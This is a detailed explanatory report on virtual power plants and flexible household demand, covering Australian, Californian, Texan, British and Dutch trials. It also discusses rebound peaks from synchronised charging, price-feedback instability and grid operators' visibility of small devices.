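The third case, on 31 March 2021, was almost a repeat of Hornsdale's. After a unit at Loy Yang A tripped, a VPP that AEMO does not name responded too weakly because its droop setting was 7% instead of 0.7%. By the formula used for Hornsdale, a battery set to 7% delivers only a tenth of its full power at 49.5 Hz, the frequency at which the correct setting would deliver all of it. The incident occurred more than 16 months after Tesla had corrected Hornsdale's setting. The VPP's operator then gained direct control of the setting and added safeguards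 against changing it without AEMO's approval.

The trial's measurement rules were less strict than the ordinary ones, which required a reading every 50 milliseconds at each site that sold the fastest reserve. All eight fleets chose a cheaper option, with one reading per second at each home and a single high-speed meter in each region. An inverter whose output swung up and down within a second could look steady in the one-second readings. AEMO measured the response at the battery, but an appliance switching on in the same house could cancel some of the benefit to the grid. It collected data on the homes' other consumption to check for this.

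A battery may also have to reduce its frequency response to protect the local wires. Tesla supplied an example from one house, where the Powerwall cut its response once the voltage reached 250 volts. The aggregator has to allow for such cuts when it decides how much reserve to sell.

### Forecasts and price response in the trial

AEMO called the VPPs' forecasting ability "promising" in its second report on the trial (AEMO). In its final report, it concluded that their forecasts were too inaccurate for the fleets to join its market systems without changes. The VPPs' average error of 12–13% was barely smaller for forecasts made five minutes ahead than for those made a day ahead, while the error for large solar farms more than halved.

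The forecasts improved surprisingly little closer to the time, even though the aggregator could by then see how full most of its batteries were. AEMO said the forecasts needed to keep up with changes in the batteries' charge, and the VPPs needed to follow their schedules more closely. The errors didn't matter much for 27 MW of batteries. At today's scale of about 300 MW, an average error of 12% would be 36 MW, though aggregators may have improved since 2021.

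On 14 March 2021, a transmission line was out of service and AEMO needed to keep demand on South Australia's scheduled power stations above 400 MW. The VPPs charged less that afternoon than they had forecast, and demand fell below the 400 MW minimum when extra charging would have helped. The state also had to cut back rooftop solar that day. On 11 October 2020, an earlier day of record low demand, the batteries had added about 5 MW of useful demand, but their forecasts were badly wrong then too.

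The batteries' response to energy prices was smaller and less predictable than AEMO's planning models assumed. Most served the house first, and some customers' contracts restricted what the aggregator could do. Faults in home wifi or mobile networks also made control harder, since they could put as many as 30% of a fleet's batteries out of contact at once. The frequency response did not depend on these networks, which may help explain why it was the more reliable service. By the trial's second summer, the fleets were regularly charging during the day and discharging in the evening, when prices are often high.

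AEMO also commissioned a survey, which more than 2,400 customers completed. Their most common reason for joining and staying was to save money. They knew they were handing over some control of the battery, and wanted to see how much energy it had supplied and what they had earned from it.

### What California pays home batteries to do

California's largest scheme is Demand Side Grid Support (DSGS), which the California Energy Commission launched in August 2022 after a series of grid emergencies. Batteries could join from 2023. Under the scheme, Tesla and other aggregators discharge home batteries when the day-ahead wholesale price passes $200 per megawatt-hour. Batteries must also respond to grid emergencies, and aggregators must run a test in any month without a full-length event.

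California pays for the power that batteries deliver rather than for enrolment. *The Demand Side Grid Support Program* (Hledik, Peters and Lohiya, 2025), a study by the consultancy Brattle, puts the rate at about $62 to $83 per kilowatt per season. Tesla and the solar and battery company Sunrun commissioned the study.

The California Energy Commission's *Staff Analysis of the DSGS Program 2024 Performance Data* (2025) reviews the first full season, 2024. By October, 14 companies had enrolled 37,558 customers. Aggregators ran price-triggered events on 16 days, totalling 26 hours. The extra output from batteries rose from 52 MW in May to 103 MW in October as more customers joined.

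"Extra" here means output above what the same batteries supplied at the same hour on days without events. Home batteries discharged at 56% of their rated power on average during events, but only 33.5% was extra. The rest would have powered the house on an ordinary evening. The Commission says these percentages don't measure a VPP's performance, because owners may keep energy for power cuts and their own use. That caveat is fair to the aggregators, but a grid operator that needs 100 MW still has to know how many batteries will provide it.

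The staff found that the state tended to pay for more capacity than the grid had gained, especially in midsummer. The payment rules assumed that without an event, every battery would supply the house at a fixed rate, about 1 kW for a 13.5 kWh battery. That was close to the September average between 4 and 9 p.m., but ordinary battery use peaked between 7 and 8 p.m., when most events took place. In all three statewide two-hour events, the batteries' extra output was lower in the hour with the higher price, even though their total output was almost level.

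The 2024 analysis used data from the aggregators' own systems rather than from utility meters. The Commission published the anonymised battery data, so other analysts can repeat the calculations, but they can't use it to check whether the readings were right.

DSGS also covers other customers, and their enrolment was a poor predictor of delivery too. One option pays aggregators of demand response for capacity beyond what they have already promised elsewhere. It had 117 MW enrolled in October 2024 but showed only 12.5 MW of additional capacity. Another option pays customers, mostly large ones, to cut consumption or run backup generators in emergencies. On 24 July 2024 the grid operator issued an emergency watch that lasted over six hours. The state paid these customers for 2.28 MWh of reductions and 91 MWh of standby. The reductions may have been small because most customers only had to be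 ready, rather than because they failed to respond. Home batteries ran for one hour that evening because of the price trigger.

### The test of 29 July 2025

On 29 July 2025, several aggregators discharged more than 100,000 customers' batteries from 7 to 9 p.m. In *Power to the People*, PG&E called it the largest test of its kind in California "and maybe the world". Brattle initially estimated the average output at 535 MW in *Assessing VPP Performance* (Hledik, Peters and Lohiya, 2025) and later raised the estimate to 539 MW.

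Most of the output, 476 MW, came from batteries in DSGS. The other 64 MW came from the utilities' Emergency Load Reduction Program, which includes Tesla's scheme with PG&E. Sunrun's customers supplied 361 MW and Tesla's 174 MW. Tesla-made batteries supplied 459 MW, 85% of the total, so a fault in Tesla's equipment or firmware could have affected far more than the customers it managed itself.

The batteries held a steady output for the full two hours. The test coincided with the day's peak in net demand (demand minus wind and solar power), and the batteries met about 1.9% of that peak, according to Latitude Media's *Running the numbers on Tesla and Sunrun’s massive California VPP test*.

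Brattle's analysts were outside consultants, but Sunrun and Tesla paid them and supplied the data. The 539 MW is the batteries' raw output, including power they would have supplied anyway. Hledik and colleagues compared it with the previous evening's output and judged that most of it was additional. The California Energy Commission's estimate of 411 MW for the extra output of all home batteries in DSGS in July supports that judgment. If that figure mostly reflects the same test, about 65 MW of the scheme's 476 MW would have been supplied anyway.

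The batteries probably could not have sustained this output for much longer than two hours. Customers supplied an average of just under 5.4 kW each, or just under 10.8 kWh over the whole test. A single Powerwall with a 20% backup reserve can supply 10.8 kWh. Some homes have larger systems, but many batteries must have had little usable charge left by the end. In the 2024 season, no home battery in DSGS had enrolled to provide power for more than two hours.

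### The rest of the 2025 season

The July test makes the season's performance look better than it was. The table compares the capacity enrolled in the battery programme with the extra output from home batteries. The enrolment figures come from the Commission, and the output figures come from Emery (2026), in *Demand Side Grid Support Program Guidelines*.

| Month in 2025 | Enrolled capacity | Extra output | Share |
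|---|---|---|---|
| May | 602 MW | 355 MW | 59% |
| June | 631 MW | 370 MW | 59% |
| July | 707 MW | 411 MW | 58% |
| August | 723 MW | 299 MW | 41% |
| September | 754 MW | 269 MW | 36% |
| October | 768 MW | 453 MW | 59% |

The aggregators estimated enrolment themselves and included a few business batteries, so the true shares for homes are slightly higher. With the business batteries included, October's output was 484 MW, or 63% of enrolment.

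Output fell by about a third between July and September while enrolment kept growing. Heat can put heavy strain on California's grid in those months. Households may have been using more of their batteries' energy themselves, since the staff had found in 2024 that ordinary battery use seemed to vary with temperature. But ordinary use varied by only about 30% over that season, and from a low base, so higher household use probably explains only part of the drop.

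Another possibility is that some months relied on a scheduled test while others had events triggered by high prices. In 2024 the staff found no significant difference between tests and price-triggered events. If one appeared in 2025, the tests would be a poor guide to what batteries do when the grid needs them, so the state should repeat the comparison.

The drop also matters for estimates of the scheme's value. Hledik and colleagues calculated that it could save California between $28 million and $206 million from 2025 to 2028, depending mainly on the cost of the capacity it replaces. They assumed that 17% of a battery's power would serve the house anyway and that the owner would hold back another 20%, leaving 63% for events. At that share, the batteries would have delivered about 446 MW in July, not far above the measured 411 MW, and 475 MW in September, when they delivered only 269 MW.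 Lower delivery would reduce the total savings, but the scheme could still be worth its cost because the state would also pay less.

A newer DSGS option, for thermostats, water heaters, car chargers and other devices, performed better relative to its enrolled capacity. Aggregators estimated its capacity at 18.1 MW in July, and it delivered 21.7 MW. In September they estimated 17.4 MW, and it delivered 18.8 MW. Both results come from tests, because the option responds only to emergency alerts and California had none in 2025.

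### California's funding in 2026

By the end of November 2025, DSGS had more than 448,000 participants and over a gigawatt of capacity, according to Bennett, Corona and colleagues' *Demand Side Grid Support and Distributed Electricity Backup Assets Status Report*. The capacity figure is the aggregators' estimate. In October, 211 MW of the capacity came from generators that burn fuel.

The state had planned to spend $314 million on the scheme but has allocated only $109.5 million, according to the California Energy Commission. The money ran down quickly because the scheme succeeded with batteries. Emery put spending at about $51 million in 2025, up from $14 million in 2024, which left roughly $33 million. For 2026, the agency's staff proposed suspending the emergency option for large customers and closing the battery option to almost all new aggregators. The existing money would pay for about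 241 MW of batteries, half of what the scheme's batteries had delivered the previous October.

St. John reports in *California declines to fund its biggest virtual power plant* that lawmakers then moved $27 million from another programme to keep DSGS running through 2026. That matches the extra money in a larger budget the staff had prepared, which would cover about 530 MW of batteries. But the final state budget in August included nothing for 2027, after Governor Gavin Newsom's administration rejected a plan to provide $70 million. DSGS had about 130,000 homes with batteries at the time and nearly 75,000 with thermostats or other flexible devices.

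Canary Media reported in *Newsom finally says yes to virtual power plants* that Newsom later signed bills that would let customers earn money by using their batteries, cars and appliances to ease strain on the grid. Allsup (2026) reported in *What will it take to open California's market to more VPPs?* that in November regulators still had to put the new law into practice.

The alternatives to DSGS are weaker. St. John found that similar programmes run by the utilities have mostly failed to thrive. Aggregators can also sell directly into the wholesale market, but Leap (2026), a company that sells VPP software, says the market's rules credit batteries with much less capacity than they can deliver, so few take part and the grid operator can neither see nor control the rest. Leap would profit from a rule change, but its point about visibility is sound. A battery that leaves DSGS will probably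 keep serving its house, and the grid operator will lose the ability to call on it.

### Texas: a pilot inside the dispatch system

In Texas, ERCOT's pilot for aggregated distributed resources treats groups of homes more like a power station. Aggregators offer their fleets to the wholesale market, and ERCOT uses its dispatch program to decide whether to use them, as it does with larger plants.

The pilot started in 2022 with limits of 80 MW for energy and 40 MW for reserve. Two fleets of Tesla Powerwalls, one around Houston and the other around Dallas, were the first to qualify, in August 2023. Growth was slow at first, but had picked up by the time ERCOT raised the limit to 500 MW in March 2026. Even 500 MW would be only about 0.5% of the Texas grid's record demand of July 2026.

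In principle, this design could produce better evidence than California's. ERCOT's program can call on a fleet in any five-minute interval, so analysts could compare thousands of instructions with the output that followed, instead of relying on a few evenings. Enrolment figures and size limits don't measure how well fleets follow instructions. ERCOT also has doubts about the pilot's growth, so the 500 MW limit should not be counted as available supply.

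### The United Kingdom: millions of customers, small responses

Britain's Demand Flexibility Service began in the winter of 2022–23, when the grid operator, now called NESO, feared a shortage of gas and electricity. About 1.6 million homes and businesses signed up. The operator credited them with cutting peak consumption by more than 3,300 MWh over 22 events. Two events, on 23 and 24 January 2023, responded to tight supply, and the rest were tests.

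Most households took part manually, by putting off cooking or laundry when their electricity supplier sent them a message. The results are therefore better evidence of people's willingness to respond than of automatic control, unlike those from the Australian and Californian batteries.

The average event saved about 150 MWh, or less than 0.1 kWh for each customer who had signed up. Far fewer customers joined any one event, so those who did must have saved more than that on average. But if 500,000 homes took part and their baselines were 0.1 kWh too high, the savings would be overstated by 50 MWh, a third of the average total.

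NESO has since turned the service from an emergency measure into one that competes on price with other sources. Aggregated homes can also join the Balancing Mechanism, the market in which NESO tells power stations and other units to raise or lower their output shortly before delivery. In 2022 the supplier Octopus Energy tested this with electric cars that could send power back to the grid.

Each unit in the Balancing Mechanism must state in advance what it plans to produce or consume, and its response is measured against that plan, so the aggregator's forecast serves as the baseline. If a fleet of car chargers plans to draw 10 MW but would have drawn only 8.8 MW without responding, a fall to 7 MW looks like a 3 MW response when the real response is 1.8 MW. This 12% forecast error, the same as in AEMO's trial, overstates the response by two-thirds.

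### Comparing delivery rates

| Fleet | Delivered | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Australian VPPs, Callide trip, January 2021 | 102–110% | Reserve the VPPs had to provide |
| Californian thermostats and other devices, July 2025 test | 120% | Enrolled capacity |
| Californian home batteries, October 2025 | 59% | Enrolled capacity |
| Californian home batteries, September 2025 | 36% | Enrolled capacity |
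| Californian market demand response, October 2024 | 11% | Enrolled capacity |

The Australian result looks much better than the Californian battery results partly because the Australian target was easier to meet. An Australian aggregator could decide how much reserve was safe to sell and keep some batteries spare. California's enrolment figures are estimates of what a fleet might provide over a whole season. A Californian aggregator that promised 250 MW for a particular September evening, out of 754 MW enrolled across the scheme, might well have kept its promise. For planning, it is safest to count what a fleet has delivered in the same month and at the same hour, and to ignore enrolment.

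The number of events is also too small to rule out occasional large failures. California had 13 days of statewide battery events in 2024, and output did not collapse on any of them. But a fleet with a one-in-five chance of failing each day would still have no failures in 13 days about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). A fault in a shared cloud service or firmware update could cause such a failure.

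Most Californian events also came with a day's notice because a day-ahead price triggered them, and aggregators could choose the date of a test, so they had time to charge the batteries first. The Australian disturbances came without warning, but responding to a change in frequency uses little energy, so they did not test whether a battery could keep discharging for hours.

A long heatwave would be harder for home batteries than any of these events. Households would want more of the stored energy for their own air conditioning, and owners worried about power cuts might raise their backup reserves. A battery that emptied on the first evening might not be full again by the second. Emery proposed that California's aggregators run tests on three consecutive days in August 2026, which would show how much output falls by the third evening.

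## Synchronised switching and rebound peaks

An aggregator's fleet is valuable because thousands of devices can act at the same moment, but they can also do so when nobody wants it. Cars start charging together when a cheap tariff begins, and batteries respond together to the same published price. Air conditioners that an aggregator has held back all restart when the demand-response event ends, because every room is warm. A timer or a simple rule can cause all of this without a learned model.

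### A hundred thousand cars at midnight

If 100,000 electric cars all start charging at midnight, each at 7 kW, demand jumps by 700 MW. That is nearly as large a disturbance as the loss of the 750 MW Kogan Creek unit in 2019. On a 50 Hz grid with 100,000 megawatt-seconds of energy stored in its rotating machines, frequency would start to fall by 0.175 Hz per second.

If each charger waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, demand rises by about 70 MW a minute instead, which reserves and five-minute dispatch can follow. But the delay doesn't lower the peak. A car that needs 14 kWh charges for two hours, so by ten past twelve all 100,000 are charging and demand is still 700 MW higher.

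If the cars start charging at evenly spaced times over W hours and each charges for T hours, the peak is 700 × T ÷ W megawatts when W is longer than T. If each charge takes two hours, spreading the starts over four hours halves the peak.

Great Britain has made a random delay compulsory for new home and workplace chargers. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must by default wait up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely. A half-hour maximum would cut the ramp in the example to 23 MW a minute, but the plateau would still be 700 MW.

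The owner can cancel the delay. It also doesn't apply if another system has already added an equivalent one, or while the charger is providing "response" services to the grid. The exemption for response services is sensible because frequency reserve would be useless if it came ten minutes late, but it removes the protection if a faulty command reaches a whole fleet.

The delay also offsets a side effect of the same regulations. Chargers come with default charging hours that avoid the weekday peaks, which the regulations define as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Households that never change the setting may therefore all start charging at 10 p.m.

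Electricity markets also cause generators to change output at the same time. If demand rises steadily by 600 MW an hour but generators sell in hourly blocks, their output jumps by 600 MW at each hour and is up to 300 MW too high or too low in between. European grid frequency has long tended to deviate around the turn of the hour for this reason. Quarter-hour blocks cut the steps to 150 MW and the largest gap to 75 MW. European rules now require quarter-hour settlement, which Sweden adopted in May 2023 (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026, *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*). Fast-acting batteries can still make each step more abrupt.

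### Air conditioners that recover together

Suppose 1,000 air conditioners each draw 3 kW while running, and each runs for ten minutes in every half hour. Because they start at different times, about a third are running at any moment, and together they draw about 1 MW. Engineers call this staggering diversity, and network companies rely on it when they choose the size of a transformer.

Now an aggregator switches them all off for half an hour. The rooms warm up, and when the event ends every thermostat turns its air conditioner on, so demand jumps to 3 MW. The event saved 0.5 MWh, and the air conditioners use most of that again within about fifteen minutes. They don't use all of it because a warm room takes in less heat from outside. Many then reach their target temperature at about the same time and switch off together. Demand can swing like this for several cycles before differences between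 the houses restore the diversity.

If the event ends while the rest of the grid is still near its evening peak, the rebound can create a higher peak than the one the event avoided. Releasing the homes in groups flattens the surge, but the last group stays warm longest. Cooling the rooms beforehand also helps, although it moves some demand earlier and can create another surge if every home starts at once. Thermostats with the same factory-set morning schedule can start together even without a demand-response event.

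The water heaters in the Zurich pilot also started together as soon as the program unblocked them, but the pilot was far too small to show how a whole city's heaters would affect a grid.

Home batteries can also cause rebound peaks. If the batteries in the Californian test of July 2025 had recharged from the grid immediately afterwards, at the rate they had discharged, they would have added about 539 MW of demand from 9 p.m. Recharging them from solar power the next day avoids this but leaves them empty overnight.

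### Trials of cheap charging hours

The evidence on cars is stronger. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed six field or smart-meter studies of how price-responsive charging affects local networks, five of which found a new peak.

| Place | Evidence | Price signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta | Randomised trial with 202 car owners, July–December 2023 | Reward for charging from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. or 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. | Overloads more than doubled |
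| Netherlands | Randomised trial with 600 households | Charge for using more than 5 kW between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m. | New overloads after 2 a.m. outweighed the earlier relief |
| Denmark | Meter data from one residential substation in April 2025 and from industrial sites | Hourly wholesale price plus a time-of-use network charge | 76% of overloads fell in the cheap night hours |
| Flanders | 42,089 smart-meter profiles from 2022, combined into sample feeders | Day and night tariff | Feeders with high-power car charging peaked between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. in winter |
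| United Kingdom | Charging data from 96 households, applied to simulated networks | Lowest price from 11.30 p.m. to 5.30 a.m. | New peak around 1 a.m. once about 20% of homes had a car |
| Utrecht | Public chargers in five local networks | Day-ahead price plus a charge based on transformer loading | Congestion fell from 1.6% to 1.3% of the time |

The Alberta trial is the most informative because it compared two remedies. The reward increased off-peak overloads by 133%, while managed charging, in which software decides when each car charges, halved the total number of overloads. These overloads were hypothetical, since the researchers assigned the cars on paper to "virtual" transformers, each with ten cars and a capacity of 12 to 24 kW. At 7 kW per car, two cars charging at once would overload the smallest transformer, and four would overload the largest. The trial therefore represents a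 street where electric cars are already common.

The recent Danish data come from real equipment and include loads up to 50% above a transformer's rating, but they cover only one week at one residential substation, so they can't show how widespread the problem is. In the UK study, the night peak exceeded the evening peak once more than 30% of homes had a car, and was up to four times as high in the urban network.

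*Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) used real sessions from a charging pilot to simulate each car waiting for a cheap rate at midnight whenever its driver's needs allowed. On several days in one week, the midnight peak was well above the peak from unmanaged charging.

### Prices that respond to the cars

Hirth nevertheless thinks most simulations exaggerate the problem. Of the 38 simulation studies in the review, 34 fixed the electricity price in advance. In a real market, millions of cars charging in the cheapest hour raise the price in that hour, so some of them can charge for less at another time.

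To measure this effect, Hirth simulated 100 German households on one transformer, half of them with a car that responds to prices. With 2025 prices held fixed, the local peak rose by 260%. When prices responded to the cars, it rose by 5%. Both figures adjust for the extra electricity the cars consume. Without that adjustment, the second increase would be about 25%, which could still matter for a transformer near its limit.

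The 260% figure also depends on cars buying power to sell back later, which few cars do today. For cars that only charge, the peak rose by 119% with fixed prices and fell by 6% with responsive ones. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) argues that simulations also overstate peaks from home batteries because they keep prices fixed.

Hirth's result depends on electricity retailers correctly predicting how all the cars will respond, so that the price reflects the response before anyone charges. Hirth notes that, anecdotally, retailers don't do this yet. A national price also can't prevent a peak in a single neighbourhood. When only a quarter of local networks had that many cars, the peak in those networks rose by about three-quarters even with responsive prices.

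### How late prices can cause oscillation

The same feedback can make demand less stable if the price responds too late. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models a grid operator that knows what electricity costs to produce but not how customers will react to the price. The operator sets the price for each interval by assuming that demand will be the same as in the last one. Customers respond to that price, and the operator uses their new demand to set the next one.

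Suppose supply and demand balance at $100 per MWh. Each extra megawatt of demand raises the next price by b dollars, and each extra dollar on the price cuts demand by k megawatts. If xₜ is the gap between the current price and $100, then

xₜ₊₁ = −bk × xₜ

The minus sign makes the price alternate between too high and too low. Each swing is smaller than the last if bk is less than 1, and larger if bk is more than 1. The table starts with a price of $150 and assumes b is $0.10.

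| Interval | Price if k = 8 MW per dollar | Price if k = 12 MW per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | $150 |
| 2 | $60 | $40 |
| 3 | $132 | $172 |
| 4 | $74 | $14 |
| 5 | $120 | $204 |

For curved supply and demand, Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the price settles down if the ratio of demand's price elasticity to supply's stays below one at every price. Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. In the example, the ratio at the balancing price is 0.8 in the middle column and 1.2 in the right-hand column. Batteries and automatic demand response raise the elasticity of demand, so they push a market towards instability.

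The model leaves out the capacity limits of lines and generators. On a real grid, the swings would eventually stop growing because batteries fill up and cars finish charging. The model's practical lesson is that if customers or their retailers tell the operator in advance how much they would buy at each price, the operator can find the balancing price directly instead of repeatedly adjusting towards it. An operator could also smooth the price, but customers would then respond to a less accurate measure of what electricity costs.

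Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues (2016), in *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models*, added customers whose postponed consumption accumulates, as it does when a house delays its cooling. When the model also included a large enough penalty for departing from normal consumption, prices could settle faster and under a wider range of conditions. A thermostat's comfort limits may have a similar effect, since they restrict how much cooling can be postponed.

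### Overshooting the Dutch balance signal

The Dutch balancing market has had a problem much like the one in this model. Trading companies there are financially responsible for keeping their own supply and demand in balance over each quarter-hour. If the whole grid is short of power, a company with a surplus usually earns a good price for it. So the owner of a battery or a wind farm can make money by correcting the grid's imbalance without being instructed to, which is called passive balancing.

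TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, encourages passive balancing by publishing the "balance delta", the net response it is requesting from companies that sell it balancing energy. It calculates the figure every four seconds but publishes it once a minute, according to the government gazette, Staatscourant (2022). For years, passive balancing let TenneT manage with less balancing energy of its own.

The problem started as more fast-responding equipment joined in. Suppose the grid has 300 MW too much power, and solar farms and batteries with a combined 1,000 MW of flexibility receive the signal. If they all respond in full, the grid is 700 MW short. The shortage doesn't appear in the signal until the next figures arrive a couple of minutes later, and then they all reverse.

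In March 2025 Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch network operators, sent the regulator a proposal titled *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*. It documents swings with an amplitude of 1 GW between 8 and 10 one morning. Four large sites switched on and off rapidly in those two hours, so closely together that the weather is unlikely to be the cause. The typical deviation within a quarter-hour rose from about 40 MW in late 2023 to about 60 MW in the summer of 2024. Some of the increase may be seasonal, because solar farms produce much more in summer.

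The swings were large enough to affect frequency across Europe, and TenneT came under pressure from abroad to reduce them. Two trade associations, Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, agreed that the swings were a problem and estimated them at 1 to 1.5 GW within a few minutes. Batteries were not the only cause. The swings appeared mainly when prices for reducing output were low, which is when wind and solar farms can gain by shutting down.

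On 3 December 2024 TenneT increased the delay before publication to five minutes. This discouraged some companies from reacting, but those that still reacted were using older information. In February 2025 TenneT saw some improvement, though not enough. Spectral's *The Dutch Imbalance Market* (2025) reports that TenneT later reversed the change and began adjusting its own dispatch algorithm.

Spectral, which sells forecasting models to wind and solar farms, looked at how often TenneT had to call for both more and less output within the same quarter-hour. TenneT's *Balance delta* explains how TenneT classifies quarter-hours by the balancing energy it activates. Spectral's chart shows about as many of these two-way periods with a five-minute delay as with a two-minute one, although its text also describes a 50% increase. Either way, the longer delay did not solve the problem.

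### Limiting how fast equipment may react

Netbeheer Nederland's proposal would have barred any unit reacting to the signal from changing its power by more than 20% of its capacity per minute, or 100 MW per minute for units larger than 500 MW. TenneT chose 20% to match the minimum speed of its own automatic reserve. If the market reacts faster than that, TenneT's corrections arrive late and can amplify the next swing.

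The trade associations objected that a percentage limit gets weaker as the fleet grows. With 5,000 MW of batteries, a limit of 20% per minute allows a change of 1,000 MW per minute. They also doubted that anyone could enforce the limit, because meter readings would not show whether a battery had changed its output in response to the signal or for the exempted purpose of balancing its owner's portfolio.

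In January 2026 the network operators withdrew the proposal (Netbeheer Nederland, *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid*, 2026) because the regulator could not see how they would check which units were reacting to the signal. The operators promised to submit a broader proposal later in the year.

The trade associations preferred faster, more detailed information. TenneT accepted that companies might hold back if they could see the balance in real time, but feared that some would deliberately create an imbalance when that was profitable.

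Other countries, including Belgium, face the same choice. Traders there receive the price about two minutes late. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (2026) simulated the Belgian market and found that passive balancing helps until too much capacity takes part, after which the overshoots outweigh the benefits. *“Real-time price” design note II* (2025), by the Belgian grid operator Elia, sets out plans to test new price formulas, partly with self-learning bots that trade against them.

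In Finland, Fingrid (2025) planned to publish balancing prices in real time but reserved the right to stop if this threatened grid security. Withholding prices has limits, however. Tolstrup and colleagues found that companies balance passively even where the law prohibits it, because imbalance prices reward it. Larger companies with good forecasts then have an advantage over smaller ones.

Household devices could bring the same problem to local networks. CE Delft's *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025), a Dutch consultancy report, estimated that devices responding together to the national imbalance could cause extra local peaks in about 200 quarter-hours. The network company couldn't plan for these peaks, because the signals appear only shortly beforehand. CE Delft also expected large batteries to meet much of the national need, leaving household devices less to respond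 to.

### Chasing four quarter-hours in Texas

In Texas, large customers respond to a price they don't know until later. The state divides much of the cost of its transmission lines according to how much each customer uses during the 15-minute interval of highest demand in each of June, July, August and September. The industry calls this 4CP, for "four coincident peaks". The charge was about $67,000 per MW in 2023, according to Grid Status' *Predicting Coincident Peaks in ERCOT’s 4CP Program*.

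Cutting demand by one megawatt for four quarter-hours reduces consumption by only one MWh. A cryptocurrency mine that uses 100 MW can therefore save $6.7 million by switching off for a total of one hour, if it picks the right four intervals. Few businesses earn close to $67,000 per MWh, so large customers have a strong incentive to try. A factory with its own battery can discharge it during the likely peak and keep working.

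Nobody can be sure which interval had the month's highest demand until the month is over, and customers' attempts to avoid that peak can shift it to another time. Suppose demand is heading for 85,000 MW at 5 p.m., but 3,000 MW of flexible load switches off from 4.30 to 5.30, reducing demand at 5 p.m. to 82,000 MW. When the load returns, demand at 5.45 may reach 83,000 MW and become the month's peak, so customers who switched back on too early still pay. Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* calls this an "ouroboros" (a snake eating its own tail) and describes storage as another influence on the outcome.

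To be safe, customers switch off more often than they need to. Grid Status calculated that a customer relying only on ERCOT's operating data would have had to switch off for more than three times as long as a customer using Grid Status's estimates. Grid Status was offering access to those estimates, so it had an interest in the result.

The charge cuts summer peaks. But ERCOT concluded in April 2026 that it does little when the grid is under most stress, which is now in the evenings and outside summer, when demand is high relative to wind and solar output.

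Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, directed the utility commission to review the cost-allocation method, according to comments by the electricity company NRG (2025). In *Inside the PUC's Cost-Allocation Overhaul with PUC Chairman Gleeson*, the commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, discussed a move to twelve monthly peaks and the overhaul's December deadline. A minimum charge would stop large customers from avoiding their whole share of the costs by switching off at a few predicted moments.

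Twelve peaks would give customers a reason to cut demand in winter too. TheEnergyMag's *Texas’ Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* (2026) warns cryptocurrency miners that they might have to watch for peaks all year. If the total cost stayed the same, each interval would be worth about a third as much, or roughly $22,000 per MWh. That is still far more than most customers could earn by continuing to run, so they would probably keep trying to avoid the peaks. The minimum charge seems more likely to change their behaviour.

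### Staggered prices and central schedules

Staggering start times can lower the peak, which a ten-minute delay can't do. If the 100,000 cars are split into four groups whose cheap periods begin at 10 p.m., midnight, 2 a.m. and 4 a.m., and each car charges for two hours, the peak falls from 700 to 175 MW. The groups have to be mixed within each street, because if every house in a suburb belongs to the midnight group, the local transformer still gets the full surge.

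Staggered prices also reflect the cost of electricity less accurately. If electricity is cheapest at 3 a.m., some customers have to pay more than others at that hour just so that they don't all use power at once. Hirth concludes that responsive wholesale prices weaken the case for staggering, but that it still has some merit where electric cars are unusually common.

A central program can set a different charging time for each car and allow for when its driver leaves, but it prevents a local peak only if it includes the local limit. In the UK trial, the night peak formed even though an aggregator scheduled the cars. An optimiser given the price but not the transformer's capacity will put every car in the same cheap hours, much as batteries with the same bidding software rebid at similar times.

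Adding the limit to the optimisation problem is simple. For each transformer, the total power of the cars plus the rest of the load must stay below its capacity. Getting several companies to share that capacity is harder, because cars on one street may belong to customers of different aggregators. The Utrecht trial handled this by setting a network charge at one of three levels, depending on how heavily loaded the transformer was. It also capped charging at the cheaper levels, so that cars moving away from one peak didn't create another.

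Hirth describes a model by Lilienkamp and colleagues of 15 million German electric cars in 2030, in which prices respond to charging and every local network has a limit. The cars still add up to 40 GW of demand in a single hour, and the program has to move as much as 7.8 GW of it to other times to protect the transformers.

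## What grid operators can see and switch off

A charging schedule can protect a street's transformer only if whoever sets it knows what the other devices on that street will do. AEMO needs similar knowledge for the whole grid. Operators of large power stations and large batteries send it bids, but it sees most home batteries, car chargers and rooftop solar panels only as a rise or fall in demand. On sunny days it may also need to turn some of these devices off.

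### Why unseen devices spoil a demand forecast

Suppose AEMO forecasts demand of 10,000 MW at 6 p.m., and has to accept offers of $400 per MWh to supply the last 300 MW. Home batteries invisible to AEMO discharge 300 MW whenever the price is above $300. Demand turns out to be 9,700 MW, so AEMO has called on expensive plants it didn't need. If it then forecasts 9,700 MW, the price drops to $250, the batteries stop and demand returns to 10,000 MW. Neither forecast can be right, because the forecast affects the price, which changes demand.

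The batteries' aggregator can solve this problem by bidding into the market. If it offers 300 MW at $300, the dispatch program accepts the offer ahead of the $400 plants, and the grid operator knows how much power to expect. AEMO's *Rule change requests* (2026) cites an AEMC estimate that bringing such devices into the market would save $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion between 2025 and 2050.

### Registers and voluntary bids

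AEMO has kept a register of small solar systems and batteries since 2020. It lists what equipment exists and where, but not how it is about to operate. AEMO told the federal government that its investigations had found persistent gaps in devices' compliance with technical settings, and suggested checking devices throughout their lives, not only when they enter the market. A draft AEMC rule from April 2026 would improve reporting on the low-voltage network, where most of these devices connect, according to PV Tech's *Australian Energy Market Commission proposes 20-year distribution planning framework*.

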